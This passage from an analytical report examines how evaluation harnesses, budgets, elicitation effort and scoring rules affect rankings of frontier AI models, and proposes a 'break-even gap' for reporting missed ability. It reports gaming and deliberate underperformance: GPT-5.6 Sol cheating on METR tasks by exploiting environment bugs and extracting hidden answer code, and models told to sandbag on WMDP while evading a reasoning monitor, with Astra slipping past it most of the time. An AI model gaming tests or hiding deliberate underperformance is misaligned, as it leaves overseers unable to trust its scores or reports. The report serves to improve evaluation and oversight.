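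ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction"). The table gives the score in percent and the total cost in thousands of dollars at each reasoning setting.

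| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37.2 points, more than Astra's 32.5-point lead over Opus 5 in the Standard harness. Extra spending does not explain the 37.2-point gap, because the adapter cost less at every setting.

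OpenAI had complained about the generic harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same effect.

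Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. Many news outlets, including TNW by its own account in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Harness effects on computer tasks

Cyber tests are closer to ordinary computer work than to puzzle games. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general harnesses on three sets of computer tasks, and also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the percentage of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that four of the models solved.

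| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 31.7 | 11.1 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 28.6 |
| Developer's own | 49.2 | 55.6 | – | – |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in the OpenHands harness and trails it by 30 in PI. It leads the open-weight GLM-5.3 by 16 points in OpenHands, ties it in openJiuwen and trails it by 8 in DeepSeek Harness. With one scored run per task, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 9 points, so the 8-point leads could be due to chance. The gap between Claude and GPT changes by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, which is about three times its own standard error and probably a real effect.

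Many of the failures had little to do with skill. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way across the study, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept repeating an editing command without the text to insert. In one such run, Kimi had designed its solution but was stopped before writing any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT usually sets its own limits, which may be part of why it does well in PI.

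Other experiments found smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in three harness settings, and their ranking was the same in all three. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness altered a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and that only the largest difference was clearly not due to chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), however, cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding test fell from 68% to 34% when evaluators replaced a specialised harness with a general one. The size of the effect probably depends on how badly the worse harness suits the model and the task.

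These results show that "slightly" is a guess, though they don't provide a correction for AISI's or CAISI's scores. GLM-5.3's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 span 11 points. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 9 points on CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark, so an effect of similar size could erase Opus 4.8's lead, but not GPT-5.5's lead of 31 points.

### Three rules for a fair comparison

An evaluator who gives every model the same harness can more easily attribute differences in scores to the models, because nobody has tuned the harness for a particular one. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on these grounds, and CAISI used the same agent and budgets for all models to keep its results comparable. A shared harness is also cheap and easy to reproduce. But the evaluator learns only which model does better in that harness, which may suit one model better than another.

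A harness tends to favour the model its developers built it on. They run that model in the harness and adjust the prompts, tool formats and error messages until failures become rare. If the model never forgets to include the text of an edit, they don't add an error message to help models that do. The model's developer may also train it in the harness, so that it learns the harness's commands and conventions. Li and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score by 0.6 points in its developer's own harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model probably had much more to learn about working in Codex.

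*Beyond Final Scores* compared the models in a shared harness, Claude Code, which Anthropic built for Claude. When GPT-5.5 and Kimi ran in their own developers' harnesses instead, GPT-5.5's average score rose by 0.019 and Kimi's by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared harness had understated both models' scores, though the order of the models did not change. A developer's own harness isn't always the best one either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT never got its highest score with Codex, its developer's harness.

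Equal budgets stop an evaluator from producing a ranking by spending more on one model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets. The difficulty is deciding what to equalise, for example tokens or money. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each model got the same money instead of the same number of tokens, DeepSeek would get about 71 runs for every one of Opus's.

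Evaluators also count tokens differently. CAISI counts output tokens in full and each distinct input token at 23%, then adds 2% of all input tokens, including those the model rereads. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct ones, but its total input reaches 20 million because it rereads its history at every step. CAISI would count 200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 669,000 weighted tokens, within its limit of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues count every token equally and would get 20.2 million. The harness also affects how far a budget goes. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in the tokens used per solved task.

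The remaining rule is to make the best effort for each model by trying several harnesses and settings and keeping whichever work best. This comes closest to measuring what a model can do and to matching how attackers would behave, since they would use whatever works. But nobody can verify that two best efforts were equally good, and outside evaluators may not have enough access to a closed model to make their best effort.

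To show that model A is weaker than model B, evaluators should do their best to raise A's score. They can test B in the shared harness or in a better one that does not supply the skill being tested. Both models should get the same budget, as large as the attackers of concern could afford.

On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 is A and Astra is B. The adapter supplies no knowledge of the games, so the evaluator can use Astra's score of 99.9%, which is almost 70 points above Opus 5's. But a fair comparison also requires a harness that suits Opus 5. Astra gained 36 points from the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting, and an equal gain would raise Opus 5 to about 66%, still far below Astra. If the evaluator used Astra's score with only the Standard harness, a 36-point gain for Opus 5 would put it slightly ahead.

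AISI and CAISI could apply the rule to open-weight models at modest cost. With the weights, they can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and try several harnesses. They could also check how A's runs end. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a run finishes normally with a result the evaluator can score, whether or not it is correct. If many of A's runs crash or stop early, its low score probably reflects a poor match with the harness. A high rate of normal finishes is weaker evidence that A has shown all its ability, because a model can finish normally and still get the task wrong.

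### Score plotted against effort

Comparing models at a single budget can hide how their ranking would change with more effort. McFadyen and colleagues plotted score against tokens used for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. On the five main benchmarks, they ran every model in the same simple harness, which let it summarise its earlier work and submit more than one answer.

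Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. Some curves were still rising at the cap, so even a generous budget gave no upper bound on those models' scores. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a flat curve may reflect a poor set-up instead of the model's limit. They tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the curves don't show whether open-weight models gain as much from larger budgets.

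AISI's curves for The Last Ones include open models, and two of the curves appear to cross. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If the token budget had run out around step 7, GLM-5.2 would have ranked narrowly first, but with 100 million tokens it only matched the older Opus 4.5. Its early lead was small enough that it could be chance in ten runs, but there would still have been no sign in the small-budget results that GLM-5.2 was weaker.

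AISI cannot tell from the curves whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, a harness that managed the model's memory better might help it get further, as the adapter did for Astra.

Spending more on a test doesn't always raise a model's score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting, which cost $48,090, and 62.7% at the maximum, which cost $26,098. It also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. An evaluator who tested only the low setting would have measured 17.5% and ranked Astra below Opus 5, which scored 30.16%.

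## How evaluators report what elicitation may have missed

To check a published ranking, a reader needs to know how hard the evaluators tried to raise the lower-scoring model's score, how they looked for sandbagging, and how much ability they think they missed. The evaluators must also have scored both models by the same rules. Reports from 2026 include some of this information. In one of the most candid, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluators did not endorse any score.

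### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. The measured time horizon depends on how the cheating is scored.

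| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 and probably ahead of Mythos.

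How evaluators should score cheating depends on the claim they want to support. Counting Sol's cheating as failure is suitably cautious when the claim is that Sol is the stronger model, but it makes it too easy to claim that Sol is weaker, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Rerunning those tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than any of the three scoring rules. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might produce more honest attempts.

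METR reports that it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to OpenAI's Codex harness. It gives no token budget and no estimate of what better elicitation might add. It reports no dedicated sandbagging test, though it saw Sol reason about the test environment. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to hide them.

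METR still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The post does not list those scores, so readers can't check this part of the comparison. The trend is also weak evidence about a model that might depart from it.

### Refusals in the GPT-6 Astra scores

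In its short safety overview for Astra, OpenAI warns that the model can underperform without being caught when testers push it to do so, but does not discuss how hard OpenAI tried to elicit Astra's abilities or how much it may have missed. In the full system card, OpenAI reports using several elicitation methods, including prompting and different harnesses, and calls the results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". More prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capabilities.

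For four of the biology tests, however, the card also gives what it calls a conservative upper bound, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. One of these is the 60-question tacit-knowledge test. The published percentages imply that Astra got 38 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. Its score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. SecureBio, which ran separate tests for the same card, leaves out refused questions. Under that rule, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%. The expert benchmark is 80%, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on the scoring rule.

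Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on the ability that refusals hide, but it does not account for wrong answers that better elicitation would correct. On ProtocolQA, the test of faults in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. It answered more than half the questions wrong, and better elicitation could have corrected any of those answers.

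OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of Astra on some harder biology tests. In one, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. The released Astra scored 0.42, Sol 0.43 and the helpful-only Astra 0.45, so whether Astra ranks above Sol depends on which version is compared. On a protein-function test, the helpful-only version did worse than the released one (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI reports the higher result, which is the right choice when it wants to show that a model is below a limit.

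Scores that are too high matter when Astra is the model claimed to be stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have seen the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this set, which is stronger evidence for the ranking than the perfect score.

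### What the sandbagging checks can detect

OpenAI instructed models to sandbag on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and measured the share of deliberately wrong answers flagged by a monitor that reads the models' reasoning. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor flagged nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal programming test, it flagged none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost nothing from either model on WMDP.

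A monitor that catches only a few deliberately wrong answers can still reveal that a model underperformed on purpose. Astra lowered its WMDP accuracy by about 16 points, or roughly 64 of the 400 questions. A monitor that caught 10% of those would raise about six flags. Six flags would be suspicious if the monitor almost never flagged honest answers, but if it flagged 2% of them, an honest run would raise about eight. A useful report would therefore give the monitor's false-alarm rate along with its detection rate.

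These experiments measure whether Astra can hide underperformance, not whether it did so on the tests behind OpenAI's risk decision. But they do affect how much evidence a monitor provides when it finds nothing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. If a monitor that would catch sandbagging 98% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.2%. If the monitor would catch it 11% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. Both figures assume the monitor never flags an honest model. So when a report compares an older model with a newer one, finding nothing may be good evidence that the older model isn't sandbagging but almost no evidence about the newer one.

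Outside evaluators can have even less information. UK AISI found that OpenAI's programming interface did not consistently return summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Apollo helped readers weigh its results by stating that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given the short testing period and Astra's frequent awareness of being tested.

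According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the company had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. Thezvi objects that, as in AISI's transcript review, a model could sandbag without revealing its intention in the transcript. Random sampling could also miss sandbagging confined to one test. If the tests produced 100,000 transcripts and the model sandbagged on a single test with 500 of them, the sample would contain only about five from that test. Drawing a fixed number from each test would give better coverage for the same effort.

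### Anthropic's comparisons between Claude models

As it had with Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged its next models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. In July, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. In September, it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could help make known chemical and biological weapons but had not reached CB-2, its level for help with novel ones. Its reasons were that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

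The first reason is a comparison of scores, and Anthropic's summary does not quantify "modestly". The comparison also carries over any error in Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1, which it had made with some uncertainty three weeks earlier. If the tests missed ability in Mythos 5.1, closely resembling it does not make another model safer.

The second reason is more informative because it concerns particular failures. But some weaknesses may come from poor elicitation. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July card, thezvi reports that Anthropic attributed Opus 5's weaker performance in biology partly to its habits of checking its own work unproductively and over-engineering its answers. A better harness or a little fine-tuning might correct habits like these, so a report that relies on them should describe what the evaluators did to correct them. Thezvi also complains that models now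 score so high on the autonomy tests that Anthropic has to rely on general impressions. A test can't rank two models that both score near 100% on it.

In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Evaluators should report the size of the gap with Mythos 5.1 here too, because even a little capability that the test missed in Opus 5.5 could close it.

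Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its view that Opus 5.5 does not greatly speed up AI research. One of the external tests was by METR (2026), which calls its evaluation preliminary. METR used five tasks and had API access for 10 business days. It did not set out to check Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment, so its results are not evidence against sandbagging.

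Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. To apply this warning to a ranking of models, a reader would still need to know how many points the underestimate could amount to on a test.

### What reporting standards ask for

The STREAM standard, published in 2025, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Its items include which version of the model developers tested, how they elicited its abilities, which safeguards were active, and how uncertain the scores are. With these details, a reader could tell if one model in a comparison was a helpful-only version and the other was not.

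Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to elicitation that reduces the risk of missing abilities, including those a model hides by sandbagging, and that matches what malicious users could realistically do. This is close to what a ranking requires for the model claimed to be weaker. But a developer could meet this commitment for two models using different tools and scoring rules for each, in which case their scores should not be compared.

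The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results, including statistical uncertainty. This uncertainty is the easiest part of the problem to report, because evaluators can calculate it from the test results.

### Sampling error and missed ability

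Suppose A's 52% and B's 60% each come from 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 8-point lead, from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. Since the whole interval is above zero, chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation for B's lead.

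This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can get a narrower interval by accounting for how often both were right or both were wrong. For example, if B alone answered 180 questions correctly and A alone answered 100 correctly, the interval is about 4.8 to 11.2 points.

Neither interval accounts for missed ability. Both describe how the difference would vary if the evaluators repeated the same procedure on new questions, and a procedure that misses 10 points of A's ability would miss about 10 points every time. With 10,000 questions per model, the interval would narrow to 6.6–9.4 points, but A could still be the stronger model. A narrow interval may even mislead readers who think it covers every kind of error.

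### The break-even gap

The break-even gap is the amount of missed ability at which the ranking reverses. For A and B, it is 8 points, minus any points B gained by being taught. At the lower end of the first interval, only 3.7 points of error would erase B's lead.

The gap is easier to judge as a share of A's failures. A missed 480 questions, so it would match the other model's score if it could really answer 80 of them, or one in six. An evaluator can then ask whether some untried method might plausibly correct that share of A's wrong answers.

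Medical statisticians use a similar method, tipping-point analysis, when patients drop out of a clinical trial. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 58 recover on the drug. On the placebo, 45 recover, 40 do not, and 15 drop out before anyone records their outcome. The drug loses its lead only if at least 13 of the 15 dropouts recovered. That is 87% of them, compared with 53% of the placebo patients who stayed, so the lead looks safe. In practice, statisticians usually look for the point at which the result stops being statistically significant, which takes fewer recoveries among the dropouts.

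Applying this method to AI models is an illustration, not an established reporting practice, and the analogy is imperfect. The trial's statisticians know that 15 outcomes are missing, but an evaluator can't tell which of A's 480 wrong answers conceal an ability. The worst case therefore has to include all 480, which makes it much worse than the trial's. The patients who stayed in the trial also give some idea of how the others fared, whereas A's correct answers are little evidence of whether it held back on the rest.

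Still, the break-even gap is a quick way to tell strong rankings from weak ones. The table applies it to Astra's and Sol's scores from the Astra card, in percent. The first two tests, both from SecureBio, cover biology, and the others cover cybersecurity. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores where the card gives the number of tasks.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Break-even gap in points |
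|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Astra, 65.9 | Sol, 66.5 | 0.6 |
| WCB | Astra, 61.6 | Sol, 67.6 | 6.0 |
| FrontierCyber | Sol, 15.0 | Astra, 38.1 | 23.0 |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Sol, 68.7 | Astra, 99.2 | 30.5 |
| Sandbox Bench | Sol, 4.5 | Astra, 45.5 | 40.9 |

Almost any ability that testing missed in Astra would reverse the first ranking, and SecureBio sensibly calls those two results broadly comparable. Missed ability is much less likely to reverse the last ranking, because Sol solved only one of Sandbox Bench's 22 tasks and would have to solve nine more to catch up with Astra. The sampling error is still large with so few tasks.

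### A sample statement for A and B

An evaluator could report the comparison of A and B as follows. All the details are invented.

> Model A answered 52% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answered 60%. The 95% interval for B's lead is 3.7 to 12.3 points, which covers only sampling error. We fine-tuned a helpful-only version of A in three separate runs on 400 expert demonstrations, and also tried six prompts and two harnesses. We chose the best method using separate questions. We prompted B without worked examples and did not fine-tune it. Each model had one attempt per question, and we counted B's four refusals as wrong. The ranking reverses if we missed more than 8 points of A's ability. When we hid 30 points of ability in another model from A's family, the same procedure recovered 27. A monitor found no sandbagging by A, but it caught only 40% of the cases we planted, so we give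 this result little weight. We think we probably missed less than 4 points of A's ability, but we cannot rule out more than 8. We conclude that A is probably less capable than B on this test, for users who cannot train either model.

From the statement, readers can see which model received more effort and why that supports the ranking. A reader who thinks a sandbagging model would resist fine-tuning far better than the model with the planted lock can also reject the 4-point estimate and still use the 8-point figure. They would have a reason to think this, because fine-tuning left at least 19 points hidden in one of the locked Mistral models.

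If the evaluators had no evidence about ability they had missed, they could replace the last paragraph with one sentence: "B scored higher, and we do not know whether we missed more than 8 points of A's ability." That would be accurate, but less useful to a developer who wants to release A.

### Objections

Developers may not want to reveal how they test their models. METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Secrecy makes it hard to judge elicitation effort, though it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing the break-even gap, which can be calculated from two published scores. A developer can show the details to an outside evaluator who publishes an opinion on them, but the public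 then has to trust that evaluator and needs to know who could edit the opinion. For example, METR drafted its summary for the Opus 5.5 card, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off on the final text.

Describing what raised a score on a weapons test could also help an attacker. OpenAI withholds its detailed biological threat scenarios from the public for a similar reason, but shares them with selected outside experts. Evaluators can usually report the type of method and the size of the gain without publishing the prompts or demonstrations. Even that could show someone who has a model's weights which methods are worth trying, so reports on open-weight models may have to be vaguer.

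The effort required is a stronger objection for outside evaluators with only days of access. They can reduce it by concentrating on A and trying each new method on a sample of the questions A got wrong. Suppose they pick 60 of A's 480 wrong answers at random, and A gets two of those questions right with a new harness. The best estimate is that A would get 16 of the 480 right, which would add 1.6 points to its score. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 10% of the 480, or just under 5 points. This is below the break-even gap of 8 points, but the limit applies only to that harness. The evaluators should also rerun the old harness on the same 60 questions, because A will get a few right by luck on a second attempt.

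Finally, a number for missed ability may look more exact than it is. A calculation can sometimes establish little, as METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours shows, and an estimate of missed ability would often depend on model organisms that may not resemble the model under test. The break-even gap avoids part of this problem because it is not an estimate of what the evaluators missed. It could still mislead readers who mistook 8 points for a safety margin shown to be sufficient, so evaluators who report the gap should put the evidence about A's missed ability next to it, or say that there is none.
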